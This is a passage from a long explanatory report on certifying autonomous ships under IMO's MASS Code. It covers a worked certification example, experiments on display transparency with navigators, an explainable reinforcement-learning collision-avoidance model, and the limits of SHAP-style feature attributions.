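The procedure has several weaknesses, though. The manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds, and an auditor with little experience of neural networks may find it hard to object to them. Testing components separately can miss the interactions that worry Ryan. Stach and colleagues also exclude remotely operated systems, so the procedure does not examine whether someone ashore could take over. It is also still a concept, which the full study illustrates with a fictitious product.

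No set of test images can include everything a ship may meet, so a certifier may also want the system to detect when it can't handle a situation. This is central to what Norwegian researchers call approvable AI, in which the system recognizes its limits and hands control to a person. Similarly, under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, and a ship that leaves its overall operating limits should enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operators.

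This gives the certifier two smaller claims to examine, that the system works inside its limits and that it reliably detects when it leaves them. The second claim is easy to test for wind, visibility or the number of ships nearby, because separate instruments can measure them. It is much harder to test for a network's own blind spots. A detector that has never learned to recognize a small wooden fishing boat may report an empty sea with high confidence, so no handover takes place. Even when the system detects the problem, the handover only helps if the operator has time to understand the situation.

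### Ship A applies for a certificate

Suppose ship A is a container ship that will run between two ports with nobody aboard, using a camera system built on a neural network to detect other vessels. The Code sets out five steps, some of which may overlap. The owner's choices and figures below are invented.

In the first step, preliminary design development, the owner writes a concept of operations, on which the rest of the process depends. Ship A will navigate itself in open water, and remote operators will steer it near port. It will sail only when visibility is above two miles, waves are below three metres and at most eight vessels are within six miles. If conditions move outside these limits, it will slow down, keep clear of traffic and call an operator. The Code requires every autonomous ship to have a master, and Ship A's will work ashore. A preliminary risk assessment identifies failing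 to detect a small boat as the worst hazard.

The second step is preliminary design approval. The owner submits a full risk assessment, a list of the rules the ship will deviate from, and a summary of which tasks people will do and which machines will do. The summary has to let the government judge the operators' workload and their decision support. The owner also submits a test plan that covers faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states.

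At this stage, the two sides agree that the detector may miss at most one in a thousand vessels longer than ten metres within two miles, and that an operator must be able to take over within three minutes of an alert. To satisfy paragraph 10.4, the owner files a description of the network and its training data and offers the operators a two-day course. The government accepts this, though a different government might have demanded an on-screen reason for every turn.

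The third step is testing, which normally starts in a simulator, but simulation should not replace full-scale trials. Once the individual systems have passed their tests, the ship can sail under a provisional certificate for a fixed period in a fixed area. Before the Code's adoption, IMO noted uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue this certificate. The final text makes the flag state responsible.

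The agreed limit on missed vessels turns out to be expensive to prove. If the detector misses a share p of vessels, the chance that it finds all of n vessels in a trial is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a thousand, this chance falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3,000. The owner therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. With one miss, the number rises to about 4,700. At 20 encounters a day, 3,000 take 150 days. The encounters also have to be independent, so a thousand video frames of the same ferry count as roughly one. Because the result is an average, a detector could pass with almost no wooden boats in the trial. The hazard that the owner identified in the first step therefore needs its own trial.

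A three-minute takeover time is easier to test. The owner can inject faults, such as a frozen camera image, when operators do not expect them, and measure how long the operators take to respond and whether they do the right thing. The same trial could show whether an on-screen explanation helps them.

In the fourth step, final approval, the owner links each test result to the plan and declares that the ship complies. Surveyors inspect the ship and the centre, and the government issues the certificates with a record of the ship's limits.

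The fifth step is operation, with annual surveys. A software update that could affect the stability of the system may require an additional survey, and retraining the detector would presumably count as such an update. If the centre takes on a second ship, the government may have to review its assumption that an operator watches only one. If the owner moves ship A to another country's register, the certificate lapses, and the new government has to satisfy itself about everything.

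### Goals or numbers

The argument for goal-based wording is that technology changes faster than treaties. The classification society DNV, in *IMO MSC 111* (2026), presents the Code as part of an effort to keep regulation in step with technology. IMO also wanted to avoid creating unintended barriers to new technology. If the Code had required a heat map for every detection, for example, manufacturers would have to supply heat maps for years, even if researchers found that they misrepresented the network. A rule that each output must be traceable to lines of code would exclude all neural networks, including any that are safer than the alternative.

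However, goals without numerical limits leave the hardest work to the people who approve each ship, and some governments are poorly equipped to do it. IMO recorded the view that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. These governments can rely on a classification society, but then the society effectively sets the standard. Two governments can also accept very different evidence for the same ship. Owners can often choose their flag, so they may register with the less demanding government.

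For navigation, the two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. The Code can keep "timely" as the general expectation while each ship's approval sets a distance or a time, and IMO can publish typical values once it has enough experience. The experience-building phase, as the U.S. Coast Guard describes it, would allow this if governments report the thresholds they accepted and the evidence behind them, as well as the number of ships they approved.

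Explainability is in a worse position, and goal-based drafting is not really the cause. Paragraph 10.4 is in Part II, which IMO describes as prescriptive, so it has no functional requirements or expected performances under it, and what it prescribes is too general to check. An expected performance could be simple. For example, remote operators might watch 20 recorded encounters, including five in which the detector misses a vessel, and have to say each time what the ship will do next and whether they would intervene. IMO could take the pass mark from experiments with navigators and borrow from the European aviation regulator's more detailed objectives for explainability.

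Before the Code was finished, Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact. The committee postponed the proposal until the experience-building phase, so governments can already certify ships under the Code without those provisions.

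## Layered displays tested on ship navigators

Some of the most relevant experiments with navigators that IMO could use to set a pass mark come from Norway. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, spent several years working out what a navigator needs to see to supervise an autonomous collision-avoidance system. His doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), includes a review of earlier experiments, an analysis of the navigator's work, a model for sorting information, a set of displays, and an experiment with 34 navigators.

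The navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more about the system, and their mental workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand what the system was going to do when the display also gave the system's reasoning. American psychologists and another Norwegian team got less encouraging results from collision-avoidance experiments, so it matters whether the three groups measured the same thing.

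### Seventeen experiments, none of them on ships

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system in safety-critical work. A search of three databases returned 1,714 results, of which 17 studies qualified. Nine were military, many of them about drones, and none concerned ships. In 12 of the 17, participants were students or other people with no expertise in the job.

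The results generally favoured transparency, but not consistently. Nine studies measured situation awareness, and some found no improvement. Only two found that the extra information increased workload.

Some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers measure situation awareness. One experiment tested the same display with both the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks questions that have right answers, and participants' ratings of their own awareness. Transparency improved the SAGAT scores but left the ratings unchanged. The reviewers suspect that such ratings measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

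All 17 experiments also made displays more transparent by adding information. Displays that gave reasons showed more information overall, so it is hard to tell whether the reasons helped or the amount of information did.

### From the navigator's job to the screen

Van de Merwe then observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and studied the COLREGs. He used goal-directed task analysis, a method that breaks a job into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. For example, a navigator whose goal is to pass another ship safely must decide who gives way, and to decide that, she needs to know the other ship's type, bearing and heading.

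This produces a long list of things a supervisor might want to know, but it does not settle how many of them belong on a screen at once. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, while showing only isolated items would not give her the full picture.

To sort the list, the team used a four-stage model of information processing that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Engineers had used the model to decide which parts of a job to automate. In a 2023 talk, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe used it to decide what a system should disclose. On a ship, the stages are detecting conditions (which objects are nearby), analysing them (which objects pose a risk), planning an action and carrying it out. The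 displays draw on the first three stages because the last involves only execution.

The displays present those three in reverse order. The team assumed that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so the minimum display contains the system's decisions and planned actions. The next layer adds the analysis behind them, and the last adds the data used in the analysis. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, call the analysis "internal reasoning" and the data "perceived information". Only the reasoning layer contains explanations, since the other two show the system's plans and inputs without giving reasons.

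To provide traffic for the displays, a navigator with five years' experience built 70 situations in a desktop simulator, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters and some with no risk of collision. Two other navigators spent a day and a half checking whether each situation looked realistic and whether they interpreted it as intended. In a second workshop, two more navigators talked through five situations with the layers added. The researchers asked how they thought the system would resolve the conflict, not how they would resolve it themselves.

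### Ship A's crossing, layer by layer

The team's published example of the layers shows a head-on encounter, but the same design fits the earlier example of ships A and B, which are on crossing courses and would collide in 20 minutes. The system plans to turn A 30 degrees to starboard.

| Layer | On ship A's screen | What the navigator learns | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and planned actions | "GW" for give way; the next action, a turn onto course 030 at 12 knots; the planned track for 18 minutes, in three steps of 1.2 miles | That A will turn to starboard, and where it will be after each step | Which ship A is giving way to, and why |
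| Reasoning | B in red, marked as a motor vessel on a crossing course; other ships that matter during the turn in orange; where A can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; the factors behind the choice of speed | That B is the reason for the turn, and that the system has recognised a crossing | Whether the system has detected every vessel, and whether its sensors work |
| Inputs | A green circle and a provisional type for each detected target; the status of the sensors | What the system has detected, and which radar echoes it has ignored | Whether there is a vessel that the radar has missed too |

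Each layer lets the navigator catch a different kind of mistake. If the system wrongly treated A as the stand-on vessel, the first layer would show the wrong label and a planned track running straight on. If the system instead mistook B for a boat engaged in fishing, A would still have to give way, so the first layer would look normal and the navigator could spot the error only from the label in the second. That error would matter if B later did something a fishing boat would not do.

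The small wooden boat that the detector missed in the earlier example is harder to notice because it has no symbol in any layer. With the third layer, the navigator can look for a radar echo without a green circle, but she has to think of doing so, and a wooden boat may return only a weak echo.

The order of the layers can hide a sensor failure. On the Royal Majesty, the first two layers would have looked normal, because the loss of the GPS signal would have appeared with the sensor status in the deepest layer. A supervisor who usually works with the minimum display would therefore need an alert that shows a sensor failure on that display, as the MASS Code's provisions on alerts would require.

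### What the 34 navigators understood

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the main experiment. In it, 34 navigators interpreted what a collision and grounding avoidance system displayed in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. In the design work, high complexity meant that obstacles limited where the navigator's own ship could turn. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

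More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency. The exception was level 2 awareness (understanding what a situation means), where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity, and the navigators could follow the system's reasoning even in difficult traffic. This is plausible, because a display that marks the dangerous ship and the water still open to A gives navigators part of the analysis that complex traffic makes difficult.

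The navigators needed longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also gave the system's reasoning. This may help explain why their workload stayed level. If the navigators could work at their own pace, they could absorb the extra information by spending more time on it instead of trying harder. A navigator with a deadline would have to read faster or skip something, and her workload might then rise.

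How much the extra time matters depends on how far away the danger is. Ships A and B approach each other along a straight line, so if A delays its turn, the geometry keeps the same shape and shrinks. After a delay of t minutes, the same 30-degree turn gives a passing distance of

1.6 × (1 − t/20) miles.

Half a minute of extra reading reduces the 1.6-mile passing distance by about 70 metres, which no navigator would worry about. If the operator ashore takes the full three minutes allowed in ship A's invented approval, the ships still pass more than 1.3 miles apart. But the share of the distance lost is the delay divided by the time to the collision. In a harbour approach with two minutes left, the same delay reduces the passing distance by a quarter, and the ship still needs time to respond to the rudder. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with time-critical applications.

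The effect of slow reading also depends on who has to act. If the system turns the ship unless someone stops it, slow reading does harm only when the system is wrong, because it leaves less time for a correction. If the system waits for approval, slow reading delays every turn, including the correct ones.

### Interpreting a display and taking over a ship

*Public defense* (2024), the University of South-Eastern Norway's announcement of van de Merwe's thesis defense, says that transparency makes it easier for operators "to decide if manual intervention is needed". That claim goes further than the experiment, in which the navigators' task was to interpret the displays. To take over a ship, a navigator must also conclude that the system is wrong, choose a better action and carry it out in time.

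The situations were not designed to test the first of these steps either. The team varied the type of encounter, traffic density, surrounding land and restrictions on other ships, but not whether the system's decision was right. It also left out bad weather and technical failures. A navigator who can follow sound reasoning in difficult traffic may well be better at spotting unsound reasoning, but nobody has shown this with these displays.

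The third step depends on the controls. In the 2023 talk, van de Merwe cited the psychologist Mica Endsley's point that transparency has little effect if the person has no means of control. An operator who understands why ship A is about to turn the wrong way still needs a working override and a connection to the ship. The talk also raised the question of whether supervisors can be expected to notice that a system has left its operational design domain, or whether the system should tell them. The green circles and sensor tables leave much of the job of noticing to the supervisor.

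### An aid that was wrong a quarter of the time

In the American experiment, the collision-avoidance aid did make errors. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) report in *When Transparency Fails* that adding a confidence figure to the aid's advice changed neither how often people followed that advice nor how safely they manoeuvred. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), by the same team, gives a fuller account and new analyses.

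Fifty-six psychology students took part online for about 45 minutes. Each saw 40 encounters between two ships on a simplified chart. After 16 seconds, an aid named Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change, and the student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 encounters, and the turn was wrong in eight of those. Half the students also saw how confident Caskade was, a figure the researchers tied to the difficulty of the encounter.

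| Difficulty | Encounters | Confidence on the screen | Advice that was actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

Students with the confidence figure followed 75% of the advice, compared with 72% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was wrong, students with the figure followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those without. The figure did not help them reject bad advice and may have made them slightly worse at it. With so few errors per student, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 26 in how often students followed wrong advice.

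The table suggests why the figure was of so little use. It ranked the encounters correctly, but it understated the reliability of the best advice and overstated that of the worst. Even the lowest figure, 65%, implied that Caskade was more likely to be right than wrong. Unless a student could judge the encounter better than that herself, the sensible response to every figure was to follow the advice, which she could have done without seeing any figures.

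Students in both groups did slightly worse than Caskade would have done alone. Following all its recommendations would have given the right response in 24 of the 32 encounters. From the rates that Pharmer and colleagues report, students in either group responded correctly in 21 or 22, because they rejected about a quarter of the good advice and accepted more than half of the bad.

However, Caskade's advice counted as "wrong" if the turn scored worse on a mixture of safety, efficiency and the collision rules, so it was not necessarily dangerous. When students followed wrong advice, the ships passed much further apart (56 to 58 pixels on the screen) than when they rejected it (about 21 pixels). The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a confidence figure changes how much people rely on an aid, but it doesn't test well whether they can catch advice that would cause a collision.

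In another experiment in the 2025 paper, 72 students first received a general explanation that Caskade considered the collision rules as well as safety and efficiency. They followed its advice to turn left, which goes against the usual rule, 61% of the time. The rate was 48% in an earlier experiment with a version of Caskade that ignored the rules. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation for the improvement. But the software had also changed, and the two experiments used different students, so the improvement may have other causes.

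If the explanation did help, that would matter for paragraph 10.4 of the MASS Code, which an owner can satisfy with documents and a training course. An operator could learn ashore how a system weighs rules against distance and would have nothing extra to read during an encounter.

### Navigators who watched and waited

Andreas Madsen, a former deck officer who teaches at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested another set of layers in a ship simulator. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) used SAGAT to measure the situation awareness of nautical students and licensed navigators. Van de Merwe was a co-author, so the two Norwegian projects share a researcher, but their layers differ. Madsen built his around the three levels of situation awareness, with labels, diagrams and simulations of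 what would happen next.

The participants preferred the layers that supported level 3, the projection of what comes next. In the crossing, such a layer might animate ship A swinging behind ship B over the next 16 minutes. But the layers did not improve awareness equally at every level, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

Madsen gave a more positive account in a talk a few months earlier, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), reporting better performance and improved level 3 awareness. His conclusions also included the phrase "refrain from intervention when necessary", which most likely means that participants in some runs should have stepped in and did not. If so, Madsen's simulator came closer than van de Merwe's experiment to the situation that worries a certifier, and the result was not reassuring.

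A projection could make a navigator passive. Working out for herself where two ships will be in 16 minutes makes her check the system's plan, but she can skip that work if the screen plays the outcome for her. The animation also depends on the system's prediction of B, so if B changes course, the picture will be wrong until the system updates its prediction.

### One reason instead of a whole layer

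*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), from a follow-on project, describes a display meant to reduce the reading by replacing the full reasoning with a comparison. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, so the display compares the proposed route with the original one and with an alternative that a navigator might have expected.

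Their planner gives each candidate route a penalty, the sum of separate terms for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and abrupt changes. It then proposes the route with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software compares the proposed route with another term by term, finds the term on which the proposed route has the largest advantage, and turns it into a short text with a distance or a rule number. The explanation is faithful but incomplete, because it draws on the numbers the planner used but reports only one term.

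The main reason for ship A's starboard turn depends on the alternative. Compared with holding course, the main reason is distance, since the ships would pass 1.6 miles apart instead of colliding. But a 30-degree turn to port would take A across B's bow with 1.8 miles to spare, slightly more than the starboard turn gives. The planner would still choose starboard because, under the rules, A should avoid crossing ahead, and the display would show that rule as the reason.

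The explanation would not mention the extra 0.2 miles, because the method only includes terms on which the proposed route does better. Such an explanation suits someone who wants to understand the system, but a supervisor deciding whether to reject the proposal needs to know its drawbacks.

Jose and colleagues also dealt with the problem of time. Their software simulates the encounter ahead of time until the planner first departs from the original route, and displays the explanation before the ship reaches that point. Four experienced officers each watched four encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. The comparisons helped them understand the system's objectives, especially when several vessels were involved, but could also add to their workload. The researchers suggest offering the comparisons on demand or only in certain situations. Feedback from four officers is enough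 to improve a prototype, but four is far too few to show whether officers decline the right manoeuvres. The simulation also assumed that the system knew every other vessel's position perfectly, so it could not include a case like the missed fishing boat.

### Whether the studies conflict

| Study | Participants | What they saw | What they had to do | Was the system wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
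| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Four levels of transparency | Interpret the display | Not one of the factors varied | Better awareness, same workload, slower comprehension when reasoning was shown |
| Pharmer and colleagues | 56 students | Advice with or without a confidence figure | Choose a turn within eight seconds | In 8 of 32 turns | No effect on reliance or safety |
| Madsen and colleagues | Students and licensed navigators | Layers for each level of awareness | Supervise in a simulator | Probably, in some runs | Uneven gains in awareness, some passivity |
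| Jose and colleagues | 4 officers | Comparisons with other routes | Accept or decline a manoeuvre | Not one of the factors varied | Helpful in complex traffic, but can add workload |

Van de Merwe's result and Pharmer's are compatible, because one concerns comprehension and the other decisions, and the displays had little in common. A student shown a figure of 67% learns that the advice may be wrong but has nothing to check, whereas a navigator can compare a red symbol marked as a crossing motor vessel with the radar and the camera view. Pharmer's experiment is therefore evidence against bare confidence figures, at least for novices in a hurry, but has little bearing on layered displays.

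The two Norwegian experiments are harder to reconcile because both measured situation awareness in trained navigators. Van de Merwe reports a general improvement, while Madsen reports a patchy one. The difference could come from the layers tested, the students in Madsen's sample, or the demands of supervising a simulated ship compared with interpreting a display. The four officers' experience of workload is too little evidence to outweigh a controlled experiment with 34 navigators, but it does suggest that the experiment's finding of no added workload may not hold for people who must also approve a manoeuvre.

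A better experiment would show licensed navigators van de Merwe's layers, give them a deadline and working controls, and include a different error for each layer to expose: a wrong give-way decision, a misidentified ship and a boat the system failed to detect. If the reasoning layer is worth the time it takes to read, navigators who have it should catch the misidentified ship more often and still catch the wrong decision in time. They may also miss the undetected boat more often, if a detailed account of the ships the system has found keeps them from looking for others.

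## A learned collision-avoidance model that gives reasons, and what seafarers made of such reasons

Jose and colleagues could extract a reason from their planner because engineers had written its separate penalties by hand. A model that learns to avoid ships by trial and error contains no such penalties. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) tried to build something similar into one. Their model, developed at Osaka Metropolitan University, learns to steer on its own, but they arranged its networks so that some of its internal values each correspond to a single task or ship.

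### How the Osaka model learns

The model is trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. It steers a ship towards a distant waypoint by setting the rudder every five seconds, at most five degrees to either side, and can't change speed. The simulator adds up to six other ships on courses that would lead to a collision in 10 to 30 minutes, then shifts each one at random, so some are harmless. For every ship, the model receives ten numbers, including the distance, bearing, relative speed, CPA and TCPA.

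The model receives a small reward at each step for pointing its ship towards the waypoint. It loses reward when another ship enters a zone around its own, and it loses more if that ship is deep inside the zone or the danger is still growing. For the simulated 340-metre ship, the zone extends about 1.2 nautical miles ahead, 0.6 to starboard, and 0.3 to port and astern.

The reward does not include the COLREGs, although the shape of the zone favours passing port to port, as the rules require of ships meeting head-on. If this model steered ship A in the earlier crossing, A would pass more than 1.5 miles from B, well outside the zone, whether it turned 30 degrees to starboard or to port. Neither turn would incur a collision penalty, even though the turn to port would take A across B's bow. Any preference for starboard would have to come from how long each turn keeps A off its course to the waypoint.

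Yoshioka and Hashimoto use a learning procedure, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), that trains two networks together. The actor sets the rudder angle. The critic estimates the Q-value, which is the reward the ship can expect from now on if it takes a given action. During training, the critic adjusts its estimates to fit the rewards received, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. Training ends after ten million steps, and the actor can then steer without the critic.

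The critic counts later rewards for less than immediate ones:

expected reward = r₁ + 0.98 r₂ + 0.98² r₃ + …

Since each step takes five seconds, a penalty five minutes away counts for about 30% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away for less than 1%. Training therefore does little to make the model turn when A and B are still 20 minutes from colliding, though the COLREGs require A to act early.

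### What the model offers as reasons

An ordinary critic produces one total, which doesn't reveal whether the ship is turning to avoid B, to avoid another ship or to get back on course. The Osaka critic adds up separate estimates for each sub-task:

Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

Each estimate depends only on the proposed rudder angle and the data about either the waypoint or one ship. Yoshioka and Hashimoto did not have to train each part on its own reward, because an estimate made without data about a ship can't account for penalties that ship causes.

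A low estimate for a ship means the critic rates that ship as dangerous. To find out what a turn is for, Yoshioka and Hashimoto take each estimate for the chosen rudder angle and subtract the corresponding estimate for going straight. In one simulated encounter, the ship turned right at 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance figure rose. At 750 seconds it turned left, the waypoint figure rose and the collision-avoidance figure fell. They conclude that the ship was returning to its route, even though this added some danger.

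The model's other source of reasons is attention, a component that learns how much weight to give each item in a set. It is part of the actor, which uses the weights to average its data on the other ships. These weights can mislead. They always add up to 1, so a harmless ship may receive nearly all the weight once every danger has passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each ship's weight by the critic's estimate for it and call the result the model's "intention".

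The invented figures below apply these calculations to ship A's crossing, with a third ship, C, far off to port.

| | Estimate, rudder straight | Estimate, rudder 5° right | Change | Attention | "Intention" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 | | |
| Ship B | −3.0 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0.8 | −0.96 |
| Ship C | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.9 | 2.3 | +1.4 | | |

Turning right raises the total by 1.4, and B accounts for all the gain. A screen could show this by colouring B red and leaving C pale, much as Yoshioka and Hashimoto colour the ships' tracks in their plots.

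These reasons are only partly faithful. The separate estimates describe the critic accurately, because it adds them up, but the actor sets the rudder angle. The actor may have learned from the critic imperfectly and may set an angle that the critic's estimates do not justify. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that this interpretation may not match the model's intentions exactly, so they added attention to the actor. The attention weights help determine the rudder angle, but the "intention" figure has no effect on it because neither network uses it.

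Separate estimates also miss combined effects. Suppose C were instead to starboard and mattered only because it blocked the turn that would avoid B. C's figure could not reflect this, because the critic estimates C's danger without any data about B.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested the model in simulated encounters with varying numbers of ships. It kept the other ships out of its zone, and it can calculate its reasons fast enough for a live display. In one encounter, they also compared the change in the estimates with the "intention" figure. Both rose at about 600 seconds, but they followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. During those five minutes, a navigator could have seen a different account of the ship's behaviour depending on which measure was displayed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto write that further evaluation will require experts.

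The paper concludes that seafarers can understand the model, although no navigators took part in the tests. In MarineLink's *Explainable AI for Autonomous Ship Navigation Aims to Increase Trust* (2025), Hashimoto expects such explanations to "earn the trust of maritime workers". Nobody checked whether navigators could predict the next turn from the coloured tracks, though the tracks look easy to read. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf note in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025) that researchers have proposed various explanation models for autonomous vessels but have seldom validated their effect on people's trust, so they had to rely on 25 studies of self-driving vehicles for evidence.

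### Dividing the credit by Shapley values

Many explanation methods work on a finished model by altering its inputs and recording how the output changes. One of the best-known, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory paper on how to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the model's output as the winnings. Yoshioka and Hashimoto considered this kind of method too slow for real-time use.

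The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include j, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such S. The last bracket is what j adds to the score once the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The share is therefore the average amount that j adds, over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

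Suppose a model scores ship A's turn to starboard at 0.2 without the passing distance or B's bearing, 0.6 with the distance alone, 0.3 with the bearing alone and 0.9 with both. The two inputs can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Distance adds | Bearing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Bearing first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (the share) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

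The shares add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the final score and the starting score.

The work multiplies with more inputs. When six other ships are present, the Osaka model receives 63 numbers about the current moment alone. These form about nine quintillion possible sets, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them.

The software also needs a rule for inputs treated as "not known", because a network can't run with an input missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the usual choices. The software can fill the gap with one fixed reference value, with values drawn from other cases regardless of the known inputs, or with values that fit the known inputs. The last two methods give the same shares only when the inputs are independent of each other, and a ship's inputs are not. Drawing values regardless of the known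 inputs might combine a vessel ten miles away with a TCPA of two minutes, which would require a closing speed of 300 knots. The share then depends partly on how the model responds to a combination of inputs that can't occur.

### What the shares leave out

A navigator who sees shares of 0.5 and 0.2 learns that the passing distance mattered more than the bearing, but not which rule the model applied, if any. The same shares could come from a model that follows the crossing rule and uses the bearing to establish that B is to starboard, or from one that turns right for any ship close ahead and uses the bearing only to establish that B is not astern.

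The shares also explain only the score for turning to starboard, not the scores for the alternatives. A turn to port might have scored 0.1 or 0.88, and a supervisor would want to know whether the choice was close. The officers who tried Jose and colleagues' comparisons found it useful to see an alternative, and three of the four wanted to select it themselves. In one encounter, three of them declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a different manoeuvre, even though their choice broke a COLREGs rule. The Osaka critic could support such comparisons, since it can rate any rudder angle.

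The shares also don't show what would change the decision. Without the distance, the model gives a score of 0.3, not the 0.4 obtained by subtracting the distance's share of 0.5 from the original 0.9. The shares are an even poorer guide to what would happen if B were going to pass at one mile instead of hitting A.

One problem is that averaging hides how the inputs work together. A second model might score 0.2 with neither input, 0.7 with the distance, 0.4 with the bearing and 0.9 with both. In this model, each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is known. In the original model, the two inputs together add 0.2 more than the sum of what they add separately. The shares are 0.5 and 0.2 in both cases, so a reader can't tell the two models apart from the shares alone.

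### When the shares are no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this weakness affects any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if, whenever one model is the sum of two others, each input's share in that model is the sum of its shares in the other two. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method.

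The remaining condition is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, using the shares to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing. This applies to predicting how the output responds to a slight change in an input, detecting whether the model relies on something it should ignore, and working out what to change to get a different output.

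A model with a single input shows why. Completeness requires that input's share to equal the output minus the baseline. If the input is the passing distance and its share is 0.5, the score is 0.5 above the baseline, but the score may be rising, falling or level at that distance. A navigator therefore can't tell from the share whether the model will turn more readily as B gets closer.

This is a worst-case result, so the shares may not mislead for every network, but they carry no guarantee when the reader knows nothing else about the network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For ship A, an engineer could vary B's passing distance from zero to three miles in small steps and record where the model stops turning. This answers the navigator's question directly, and a certifier can repeat the test.

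Correlated inputs cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The Osaka model has this problem because it receives both the coordinates of the closest point of approach and the distance to it, which can be calculated from the coordinates. Two equally good networks might rely on different inputs, so retraining could change the top-ranked input even though the ship steers much as before.

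Later work mostly looks for ways around the theorems rather than disputing them. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the output reveals. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Explaining more cases does not help, however many there are. But if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited, the same SHAP values become informative. By this reasoning, a developer who submits SHAP values to a certifier should also submit evidence that the model is simple.

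Günther and colleagues also examine counterfactuals, which state a change that would have altered the decision, such as "A would hold its course if B were going to pass at 1.4 miles". This kind of explanation is much closer to what the navigator wanted. It is informative even for complex models if it states the smallest change that would alter the decision, because the reader then knows that no smaller change would. In practice, software searches for a small change but can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

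Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by dropping completeness, which they consider too restrictive, and building attributions up from those of very simple models. The theorem therefore does not apply to their framework, but that does not show that people can infer a model's behaviour from the new attributions. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a new definition of SHAP scores because, for some models, even exactly calculated scores misstate which input has more influence.

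Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical reply. It objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until someone has perfectly defined what they measure. That is a fair defence of a developer who uses shares to look for bugs. If the shares suggest that a model relies on the time of day, she can test that suspicion, and if it is wrong she will have spent only an afternoon on it. A certifier who accepts shares as evidence has no such test unless he asks for one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) judge explainable AI in its current form unfit for the quality control of machine learning, and the theorems support that judgement for shares submitted without a direct test.

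### Sixty-six seafarers and a mocked-up assistant

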